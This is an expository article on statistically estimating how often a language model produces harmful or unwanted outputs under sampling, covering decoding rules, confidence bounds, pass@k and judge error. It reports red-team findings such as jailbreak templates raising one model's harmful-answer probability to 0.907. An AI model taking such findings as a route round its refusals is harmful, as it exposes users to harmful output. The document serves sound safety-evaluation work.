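# Estimating which behaviours a language model can reach by sampling, and how far the estimates transfer to other models

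## What it means for a language model to reach a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks an end marker or the output hits a length limit. The pick is usually random, so the same model and prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a quite different response on the next.

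Testing a language model for an unwanted behaviour is a statistical problem. The tester sees a few hundred or a few thousand sampled outputs, but the model gives some probability to an enormous number of others. The tester wants to know how likely the behaviour is across all possible outputs, and often also whether the answer will hold for the next version of the model or for a different model. Answering either question requires a definition of "the model can do this", and the obvious definition is nearly useless.

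### From next-token probabilities to whole outputs

For each token $v$ in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the logit $z_v$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probability of a whole output $y_1,\dots,y_m$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all earlier tokens in view:

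$$p(y_1,\dots,y_m\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

*BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026), a method for searching through the outputs a model could give, includes the end marker as one of the factors in an output's probability. Without it, the probability of the output "No" would include the probability of every longer output that begins with the same word. Nobody can list every output with its probability, because the number of possible sequences soon exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, as Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. In practice, researchers learn about the distribution by sampling from it.

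The decoding rule is the method the software uses to pick each token. Plain sampling draws each token with exactly its softmax probability. Temperature sampling first divides every logit by a number $T>0$, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that $T=1$ changes nothing, a $T$ close to 0 concentrates the probability on the top token, and a very large $T$ flattens the distribution until all tokens are about equally likely. Greedy decoding takes the top token at every step. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep and sample from those tokens. The formulas in *MAUVE Scores for Generative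 Models* (2022) show that tokens outside the set get a probability of exactly zero, which never happens with temperature alone.

### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a language model working as an office assistant has been told to keep a door code, 7291, secret, and a visitor asks for it. In this invented example, every output is three tokens long. The table shows the tree of possible outputs, leaving out tokens whose probabilities are too small to print. The arithmetic treats those probabilities as zero.

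| First token | Second token | Third token | Probability of the output | Gives away the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0.55) | cannot (0.40) | say (1.00) | 0.2200 | no |
| I (0.55) | won't (0.35) | say (1.00) | 0.1925 | no |
| I (0.55) | can't (0.25) | say (1.00) | 0.1375 | no |
| It (0.40) | is (0.80) | 7291 (0.75) | 0.2400 | yes |
| It (0.40) | is (0.80) | secret (0.25) | 0.0800 | no |
| It (0.40) | stays (0.20) | secret (1.00) | 0.0800 | no |
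| Try (0.05) | using (0.40) | 7291 (0.50) | 0.0100 | yes |
| Try (0.05) | using (0.40) | email (0.50) | 0.0100 | no |
| Try (0.05) | asking (0.60) | reception (1.00) | 0.0300 | no |

Greedy decoding picks "I", then "cannot", then "say", so every greedy run gives the same refusal. The two outputs that contain the code have a total probability of 0.24 + 0.01 = 0.25, so under plain sampling about one visitor in four gets the code.

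The greedy output, "I cannot say", has probability 0.22, which is lower than the 0.24 for "It is 7291". Greedy decoding picks "I" because it considers only the next step, but the refusals that start with "I" split their probability among three wordings. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) uses the term "greedy adversarial" for distributions where the best whole sequence includes a step that is only the second-best choice at that point.

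Other decoding rules give other answers from the same tree:

| Decoding rule | Probability of giving away the code | Probability of "Try using 7291" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.0008 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.040 | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.253 | 0 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 0.253 | 0 |
| Top-p at 0.7 | 0.421 | 0 |
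| Top-p at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

The temperature 0.5 row comes from squaring each probability and rescaling, which makes the first step 0.65, 0.34 and 0.005 and sharpens the later steps in the same way. The middle column goes up and then down. In this tree, cutting off unlikely tokens with top-p at 0.7 makes the leak far more likely than plain sampling does, because it removes "stays" and "secret" and leaves the code as the only continuation after "It". Top-p at 0.5 removes "It" as well. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the range for top-p, and in that range the truncation deletes one rare wording and barely changes the total.

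Real models show the same gap between the greedy output and the other possible outputs. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models, and none gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding. They then took a tree of the most likely continuations and summed the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.211 for Mistral-7B, though a greedy test would rate the two models the same.

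*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning, which tries to train a piece of knowledge out of a model. One of its questions asks for the number of a Polish bus route that replaces route 666. Three models, each treated with a different unlearning method, gave irrelevant text under greedy decoding. When sampled 64 times at a temperature of only 0.2, each model gave the right number, 669, at least once. The paper's explanation is that sampling occasionally picks an early token that greedy decoding never picks, after which the model becomes very confident about the rest.

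The same table includes a "Retrain" model, which in this field usually means one trained from scratch without the deleted text. Its most revealing sample also contained 669. A three-digit number close to 666 is not hard to guess in 64 tries, so reaching an output does not settle what a model remembers.

Scholten and colleagues found that for two unlearning methods, the greedy score was fairly close to the average over samples, though the samples varied considerably around that average. But on a set of harmful requests, with 1,024 responses to a single query, sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy answer for all three models they tested.

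### Why reachability needs a threshold

The softmax gives every token a positive probability because exponentials are never zero, and an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore conclude in *The Invisible Leash*, a study of what reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities, that without truncation, every finite output that the generation rules permit has some chance of appearing. In this sense, a model can produce any text that fits within the length limit, and so can an untrained network with random weights. But an output of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, which is too low for any practical sampling budget to find it.

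Truncation makes some outputs impossible, but asking whether a model can produce a given output is still not very useful. Top-k sampling with k = 40 allows about 10¹⁶⁰ different outputs of a hundred tokens, and changing one sampling setting makes the excluded outputs possible again without changing the model's weights.

The way out is to ask for a minimum probability. Agarwal and colleagues do this under the name "reliable reachability". They fix a confidence level $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and define the reachable set at temperature $\tau$ as

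$$\mathcal{R}_\tau(\theta)=\Big\{\,s:\ \sup_{b\in\mathcal{B}}P_b^{\tau}(s)\ \ge\ \theta\,\Big\}$$

Here $s$ is one complete output, and $b$ is a "code", a short list of numbers that steers the network by altering its internal activations. $P_b^\tau(s)$ is the probability of $s$ under that code. The set contains every output that some code in the permitted range $\mathcal{B}$ produces with probability at least $\theta$ in a single draw.

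A tester has to adapt this definition in two ways. First, the codes are specific to the *BOReFT* method, so for most purposes prompts replace them. Second, the definition covers single outputs, but people worry about behaviours. A behaviour is a class of outputs identified by a judge, which is a rule, classifier, model or person that labels each output as showing the behaviour or not. In the door-code tree, the judge only has to look for "7291". At a threshold of 0.25, the behaviour is reachable, although neither of the two sentences that show it is reachable on its own. When a model can phrase a behaviour in a thousand ways, each phrasing can fall below the threshold even if the behaviour is likely overall. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all correct answers to a question, under a stated temperature and truncation, and checking whether the sum exceeds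 a resolution $\epsilon$.

A behaviour is reachable at threshold $p$ if its probability is at least $p$ under a stated model, prompt distribution, decoding rule and judge. (This is not the $p$ in top-p sampling.) The threshold is a practical choice that depends on the number of draws. If a behaviour has probability $p$ on each independent draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ draws is $1-(1-p)^n$. For the door code, ten draws give a 94 per cent chance. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a million, ten draws give a chance of about one in a hundred thousand, which is negligible for a single user but not for a service that answers a hundred million requests.

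### Which prompt arrives and which output comes

Chance enters twice in ordinary use: some prompt arrives, and then the model draws an output to it. The per-prompt probability concerns only the draw. For a fixed prompt $x$ it is the total probability of the outputs that the judge $J$ marks with a 1:

$$p_x=\sum_{y:\,J(x,y)=1}p(y\mid x)$$

Kapoor and colleagues call this quantity harmful reachability when the behaviour is harm and the outputs stop after a fixed number of tokens. The population rate $\bar p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[p_x]$ is its average over a stated distribution $D$ of prompts. Ordinary benchmark accuracy has the same form. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines accuracy as the success probability on a prompt, averaged over the distribution of prompts.

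Two systems can have the same population rate but different per-prompt probabilities. Suppose the population rate is 0.01 in both. In system A every prompt has a 0.01 probability of triggering the behaviour, while in system B one prompt in a hundred triggers it every time and the rest never do. A user who asks system A the same question a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour. With system B, one user in a hundred sees it on the first try, and repeating the question doesn't change the result for anyone. A tester who draws prompts independently and takes one output from each cannot tell the two systems apart, however many prompts the test uses, because each output shows the behaviour with probability 0.01 in both. To distinguish them, the tester has to sample the same prompt repeatedly.

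An attacker who can rewrite the prompt at will cares about the largest per-prompt probability within reach, not about either of those numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, Kapoor and colleagues measured a probability of 0.004 on the plain harmful requests and 0.907 when they took the worst of 18 known jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to get around a refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.002 and 0.144.

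### Reachability in control theory and in model checking

In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, an outcome is reachable if some sequence of inputs can bring it about from a given starting state. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to dialogue. The starting state is the opening prompt, the inputs are the user's later messages, and a "readout map" acts as the judge, turning each reply into a measurement such as its length or the label "toxic". The reachable set contains every measurement that some sequence of messages produces at a given turn, even if nobody is likely to type that sequence. The system is controllable on a set of measurements if every measurement in the set is reachable from every opening prompt. For estimation, Cheng and colleagues therefore put a probability distribution on the inputs and discard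 any measurement whose probability falls below a threshold. For a given opening prompt, that probability is a population rate, because it covers the randomness in both the user's messages and the model's draws.

Model checking is the practice of proving that a system meets a formal specification. Its probabilistic form works on Markov chains, systems that jump from state to state with fixed probabilities, and computes the chance of ever reaching a state with a given label. Kapoor and colleagues explain that text generation is such a chain. Each state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each jump appends a token with its next-token probability, and the judge labels the states at the end. The chance of reaching a "harmful" label therefore equals the per-prompt probability. The door-code table shows this calculation done by hand. With a real vocabulary, the tree of possible outputs is far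 too large to compute in full, so practical methods prune it.

### The measured system

Every probability so far describes a whole system, of which the model is one part. Changing any item below creates a different system, which the earlier probability does not describe.

- The model, in one fixed version of its weights.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's text. It is part of what every next-token probability depends on.
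- The tools. A search result or the output of a program enters the text and shifts the probability of everything after it.
- The filters. A filter that blocks finished outputs lowers the rate at which users see a behaviour and leaves the model's own rate where it was, so an estimate has to specify on which side of the filter the judge sits.
- The decoding rule, including the length limit. A test that stops after 100 tokens cannot count what would have come at token 300. Settings vary between deployments, since people typically find a temperature by ad-hoc experiment, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026). Sometimes the tester cannot choose at all: OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, which leaves an outside evaluator with whatever rule Anthropic applies.
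- The prompt distribution. Plain requests, jailbreak templates and real user traffic give different population rates for one and the same model.
- The judge. Scholten and colleagues assume a perfect one in their derivations, and nobody has one. Kapoor and colleagues state that their probabilities are conditional on the particular judge models they used, and that exact reproduction requires the same versions.

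## Estimating by repeated sampling: how many samples are needed and what they show

The simplest way to estimate a behaviour's probability is to measure how often it occurs in repeated samples. The tester fixes every part of the measured system, chooses a number of samples $n$, draws them independently, has the judge label each one, and divides the number of hits $x$ by $n$. If 100 visitors ask the office assistant for the door code and 25 get it, the estimate is 0.25. Another 100 visitors would probably give a slightly different result, so the estimate needs an interval around it.

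### An interval around the count

The standard interval for a count like this is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the chance that a model gives a harmful output to a fixed prompt. Its lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

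where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, 0.05 for a 95 per cent interval. At the upper limit, a count as low as $x$ would have a chance of only $\alpha/2$, and any larger probability would make the count even less likely. The lower limit is the mirror image. For 25 leaks in 100 the interval runs from 0.169 to 0.347, and for 250 in 1,000 from 0.223 to 0.278. Over many repetitions of the test, at least 95 per cent of such intervals contain the true probability, whatever it is. Statisticians call a guarantee of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

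When no sample shows the behaviour, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit has a short formula, because the chance of $n$ misses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95 per cent limit:

$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 0 hits in 3,000 samples the limit is 0.000998, or about one in a thousand. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which has 0.025 in place of 0.05 and gives 0.0012. Either is legitimate if the tester picks it beforehand and names it. (Whether a zero supports a safety claim also depends on the prompts and the judge.)

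Detecting a behaviour takes far fewer samples than measuring its rate. If each sample shows the behaviour with a small probability $p$, about $3/p$ samples give a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is roughly one over the square root of the number of hits, so a 95 per cent interval of about a fifth either way takes about 100 hits, or $100/p$ samples. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand, that means about 3,000 samples to detect it and 100,000 to measure its rate. With 10 hits in 10,000 samples, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018, a factor of nearly four.

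The interval also changes in jumps. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one prompt at two temperatures. No harmful output appeared at 0.7, so the lower limit stayed at zero, while four appeared at 1.0 and the limits jumped when they appeared. After 3,000 samples with no harmful output, one harmful output on the next draw raises the two-sided upper limit from 0.0012 to 0.0019.

These jumps tempt testers to choose when to stop, but the guarantee holds only if they fix $n$ in advance. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and a tester discards any batch of 3,000 samples that contains a hit, then starts another. Each batch has a 5 per cent chance of containing no hits, so the chance of at least one such batch in ten is 40 per cent. If the tester reports only that batch, the guarantee no longer applies to the resulting limit.

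### The chance of at least one hit in k attempts

Users can ask again, so testers often want the chance of at least one hit in $k$ attempts. Code-generation researchers call this pass@k, where a hit is a correct program. The obvious estimate puts the observed rate $\hat p=x/n$ into $1-(1-\hat p)^k$. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on the code model Codex, shows that this estimate is too low on average. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With a true rate of 0.1 and $k=n=10$, the correct answer is 0.65, but the obvious estimate averages 0.49 over repeated tests.

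The paper's own estimator has no such bias. For one prompt with $x$ hits among $n$ samples it is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-x}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ outputs, picked from the $n$ without putting any back, are all misses. With 3 hits in 100 samples and $k=10$, the estimate is 0.273, against 0.263 from the obvious formula. The binomial coefficients become huge for large $n$, so the code in *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design, computes the same number as one minus a product of $x$ small factors:

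$$1-\prod_{i=n-x+1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{k}{i}\Big)$$

If fewer than $k$ of the $n$ samples are misses, the estimate is exactly 1. The estimator works only for $k$ up to $n$, and larger values of $k$ require extrapolation.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the $n$ samples must be independent completions of the same prompt. A tester with many prompts therefore computes pass@k for each prompt and averages the results. Pooling all the outputs first gives a wrong answer when prompts differ in how often they trigger the behaviour. In system B, described earlier, one prompt in a hundred always triggers the behaviour, so the average pass@100 is 0.01, but applying the formula to the pooled rate gives 0.63.

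### Ten thousand samples per query

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct demonstration of what one output per prompt can miss. The study used 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a public set of forbidden requests, without jailbreaks. Five safety-trained open models each generated one greedy output and 10,000 outputs at temperature 1 for every query. A judge model scored each output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

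| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy output | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column gives the percentage of queries for which at least one of 10,000 outputs was flagged. Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0 per cent is therefore a share of queries, not the share of its outputs that were harmful. For a query with no flagged outputs, the one-sided upper limit on the probability that an output for that prompt is flagged is about 0.0003.

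The greedy column is too coarse to rank the lower four models. Their percentages represent 5, 5, 3 and 1 queries out of 313, and the interval for 5 out of 313 runs from about 0.5 to 3.7 per cent. Greedy outputs can also vary between runs. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded harmful prompts, rerunning the same test reproduced only 12 to 58 per cent of greedy responses exactly. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on which requests it processes together, so rounding differs between runs. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges. The refusal verdict flipped in 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases, which is as large as the differences between the lower four models.

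Repeated sampling also changed the order of the models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more after 1,000 samples per query. This can happen in ordinary models because the share of queries with at least one hit is the average of $1-(1-p_x)^k$ over the queries, and its growth depends on how the per-prompt probabilities are spread. Suppose model A has a probability of 0.01 on 20 per cent of queries and model B has 0.0005 on 70 per cent, with both at zero on the rest. After 100 samples per query, A has answered 13 per cent of the queries harmfully and B 3 per cent. After 10,000, the figures are 20 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B. A's population rate is nearly six times B's, so A is more likely to give a harmful answer to someone who asks once, but B answers more queries harmfully when someone keeps asking. Researchers therefore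 have to report the number of attempts with any safety ranking.

Recommended sample sizes vary widely because they serve different purposes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single sample misclassifies 7.6 per cent of prompts as safe or unsafe, and recommends at least 3 samples per prompt for benchmarks and 10 or more for deployment decisions. Ten samples are enough to learn how a model usually responds to a prompt, but if all ten are refusals, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer is still 0.26.

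### Many outcomes at once

In their control-theory framework, Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ask which outcomes out of a whole set are reachable, rather than whether one particular behaviour is. The tester first divides the possible measurements into $N$ bins. If the judge gives categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", each category is a bin. If it gives a score, the tester cuts the range into intervals of a chosen width $\gamma$, so a formality score from 0 to 1 with $\gamma=0.1$ has ten bins. The tester then draws $m$ sequences of user messages from a stated distribution, runs a dialogue with each, and records which bins the measurements fall into. For scores, the estimated reachable set includes everything within $\gamma$ of an observed value.

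Theorem 1 gives the number of dialogues needed to catch every bin with probability $p$ or more. One dialogue misses such a bin with a chance of at most $1-p$, so $m$ independent dialogues all miss it with a chance of at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the chance that any of them stays empty is at most $N(1-p)^m$. If the tester permits a failure probability of $\delta$, solving for $m$ gives

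$$m\ \ge\ \max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

For ten bins, a threshold of 0.01 and a permitted failure probability of 0.05, the second term is $\log(0.005)/\log(0.99)=527.2$, so 528 dialogues are enough.

| Bins $N$ | Threshold $p$ | Failure probability $\delta$ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 104 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 149 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 528 |
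| 8 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5,073 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | about 3.7 million |

Adding bins increases the number of samples needed only slightly, because $N$ is inside a logarithm. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many samples. With a single bin, the formula is the zero-count limit solved for $n$. At a threshold of one in a million, plain sampling usually requires too many samples to be practical, so some methods sample from a more harmful variant of the model and correct for the difference.

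Cheng and colleagues checked the theorem on Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google. They scored the formality of 10,000 responses, treated the resulting distribution as the true one, and ran the procedure 200 times. With the prescribed 104 samples, it found every bin above the threshold in more than 95 per cent of runs. About 40 samples would have been enough for this model and task. The bound is about 2.5 times that because it has to hold for every possible distribution, including worse ones.

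The theorem covers only bins with probability $p$ or more. Sampling a bin below this threshold shows that its outcome is possible, but its probability may be far below $p$. If the bin never turns up, the theorem doesn't determine whether its probability is half of $p$, one in a billion or zero. The bins below $p$ can also have a large combined probability. With 200 equally likely outcomes and a threshold of 0.01, each outcome has probability 0.005, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any of them.

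The word "unreachable" in the paper needs the same care. In one of its examples, a developer wants to know whether prompting can bring a model's toxicity score to any value between 0 and 0.4, with a threshold of 0.001. The samples cover only 0 to 0.07 and 0.5 to 0.8, and the paper concludes that the target range is not reachable. The test supports a weaker conclusion: some part of that range has a probability below 0.001 under the developer's own choice of prompts. A person who deliberately looks for a prompt that produces a score of 0.3 is drawing from a different distribution. (The paper gives 2,204 as the sample size for this example, but its own formula gives 5,073.)

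### Outcomes reachable from most starting prompts

Theorem 2 adds the opening prompt. An outcome belongs to the target set if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of opening prompts reach it with probability $p$ or more. The tester draws $k$ opening prompts, estimates a reachable set from each, and keeps only the outcomes that appear in all $k$ sets. If

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

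then, according to the theorem, the outcomes kept by mistake have a total weight below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$. An outcome's weight is the share of opening prompts that reach it, $\delta_R$ is the failure probability allowed for each reachable set, and $\delta_C$ is the one allowed for the draw of opening prompts. The experiments in the paper use $\alpha=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.05$, $p=0.05$ and a total failure probability of 0.05. With ten bins, the cheapest way to meet these settings is about 61 opening prompts with 203 dialogues each, or roughly 12,400 dialogues.

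Keeping only the outcomes that appear every time can both exclude outcomes that belong in the target set and include ones that don't. Suppose 95 per cent of opening prompts can reach an outcome and the rest never produce it. The outcome belongs to the target set, but it appears in all 61 rounds only about 4 per cent of the time, since $0.95^{61}=0.044$. Cheng and colleagues state that the method has no false negatives, which is true only for outcomes that every opening prompt can reach.

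The estimated sets can also include outcomes below the threshold, although the proof treats each set as exact. An outcome with probability 0.04, for example, almost always turns up in 203 dialogues. If half the opening prompts give an outcome a probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.04, it will nearly always appear in the estimated set for every prompt, even though it reaches the threshold for only half of them. It is safer to read the results as the outcomes that turned up at least once from every opening prompt in the test.

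The text experiments used three small open models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the conversation openings. The simulated user then asked for a text with a given level of formality and, for up to five turns, reported the score the text had received and asked again. Coverage is the share of possible outcomes that the procedure kept. With a bare instruction, no model reached full coverage (1.0) within five turns. With five worked examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached full coverage by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

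The models ranked differently on other tasks. When the user asked for a sentence with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters, coverage was 0.61 for Gemma3-4B, 0.18 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.07 for Qwen3-4B, which often produced stock sentences about cats and mats. Gemma3-4B also had the highest coverage, 0.8, when the task was to produce a string of 1 to 10 characters. When the task was to produce an even or an odd number, Qwen3-4B reached full coverage but Gemma3-4B did not. SmolLM3-3B was accurate on average at that task but still failed the controllability test, because an average can hide a few openings from which the model never produces one of the two outcomes. The broad pattern was the same with random sampling as with greedy decoding.

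Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage rose with size for formality, string length and word length. But a model that can reach an outcome can still fail to produce it on request. The 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not carry over to a new distribution of inputs, a new judge or a new distribution of starting prompts. The five worked examples, for instance, changed Qwen3-4B's coverage.

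### The total probability of what has not appeared

A threshold on each outcome does not show how much probability all the unseen outcomes have together. I. J. Good published a way to estimate that total in 1953, building on work with Alan Turing. The tester sorts the sampled outputs into kinds and uses the share of samples whose kind occurred exactly once as the estimate. This works because, if the tester sets aside each sample in turn, its kind is missing from the other samples exactly when it occurred once in the whole set. The share is therefore the rate at which a sample was of a kind not found among the others.

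Suppose a tester sorts 10,000 outputs into "no failure" and various kinds of failure, and 30 kinds of failure occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is 30/10,000, or 0.003, so about three in every thousand further outputs should show a kind of failure that did not appear in the first 10,000.

The guarantee is much looser than the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a result by McAllester and Ortiz: with probability at least $1-\gamma$ (here a failure probability, not a bin width), the estimate $\hat M$ and the true total $M$ for $n$ samples satisfy

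$$|M-\hat M|\ \le\ \frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 10,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.051, so the proven upper limit is 0.054, eighteen times the estimate of 0.003. The typical error is smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error is at most about $0.62/n$ for any distribution, so the typical error in this example is at most about 0.008. Even this bound is larger than the estimate. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) also finds, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

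The estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts samples into kinds. If every distinct wording counts as its own kind, nearly every sample is the only one of its kind and the estimate is close to 1. The classic guarantees require the number of samples to be fixed in advance, but developers often test until the results look good enough to release. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an estimator for the total probability of unseen failures that stays valid when the tester uses the data so far to decide whether to continue.

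### Samples from the same prompt

All these formulas count independent samples. Repeated outputs to one prompt are independent as evidence about that prompt. As evidence about the population rate they overlap, because if a prompt triggers the behaviour once it is likely to do so again. The within-prompt correlation $\rho$ measures the overlap: it is 0 if every prompt has the same probability, and 1 if each prompt either always or never triggers the behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction for $n$ samples in groups of $m$:

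$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Take 100 prompts with 100 samples each and a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is $1+99\times0.5=50.5$, so the 10,000 outputs are worth 198 independent ones. If none of them shows the behaviour, the upper limit is about 0.015 and not 0.0003. New prompts help far more than new samples:

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total outputs | Effective number at $\rho=0.5$ |
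|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Correlation between answers to the same prompt can substantially reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, used 120 prompts with 20 answers each. The within-prompt correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers.

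Published results do not always allow this correction. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a test of 328 prompts with five sampled responses each. According to the card, four prompts had at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the rate per prompt. The rate per response is closer to what users experience, but readers cannot calculate it because the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

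When there are some hits, a tester can compute the error directly from the data. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adds a term for every pair of samples from the same group $c$, where $s_{i,c}$ is the score of sample $i$ in that group and $\bar s$ is the overall mean:

$$SE=\left(SE_{\text{independent}}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)\right)^{1/2}$$

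With zero hits, every term is zero, so the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. The formula is also unreliable for small tests. In simulations with grouped questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. A cruder method for a test without hits is to count prompts. If none of 100 independently drawn prompts shows the behaviour in 100 samples each, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of prompts in the population would show it in 100 samples.

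### Errors by the judge

The count also contains the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) writes the rate at which a judge flags outputs as

$$\text{flag rate}=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{true rate}$$

where FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags, and TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful ones that it catches. Suppose the true rate is one in 100,000, the false-positive rate is one in 1,000 and the judge catches 90 per cent of real cases. In a million outputs there are 10 real cases, of which the judge flags 9, along with about 1,000 harmless outputs. More than 99 per cent of the flags are false, and the measured rate is about a hundred times the true one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) draws the general conclusion that for rare behaviours the false-positive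 rate dominates the error, and missed cases matter much less.

A tester can solve the equation for the true rate, which is known as the Rogan-Gladen correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a confidence interval for the corrected rate from the judge's error rates. The correction works well for common behaviours but fails in the example, because the tester would need to know the false-positive rate to within about one in a million. Human labels on 100,000 harmless outputs would estimate it only to within about one in 10,000, which is ten times the rate the tester is looking for. Reading the thousand or so flagged outputs by hand takes much less work and removes the false positives directly, but it doesn't recover the cases the judge missed.

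Missed cases matter most when the judge flags nothing, because the zero-count limit then applies to the flag rate rather than the true rate. With 0 flags in 3,000 outputs, the limit on the true rate is 0.001 if the judge catches every real case and 0.005 if it catches one in five. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a judge that caught about that share in a live system of AI agents that handle transactions, and on one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing. A flag rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate until people have checked some of the outputs.

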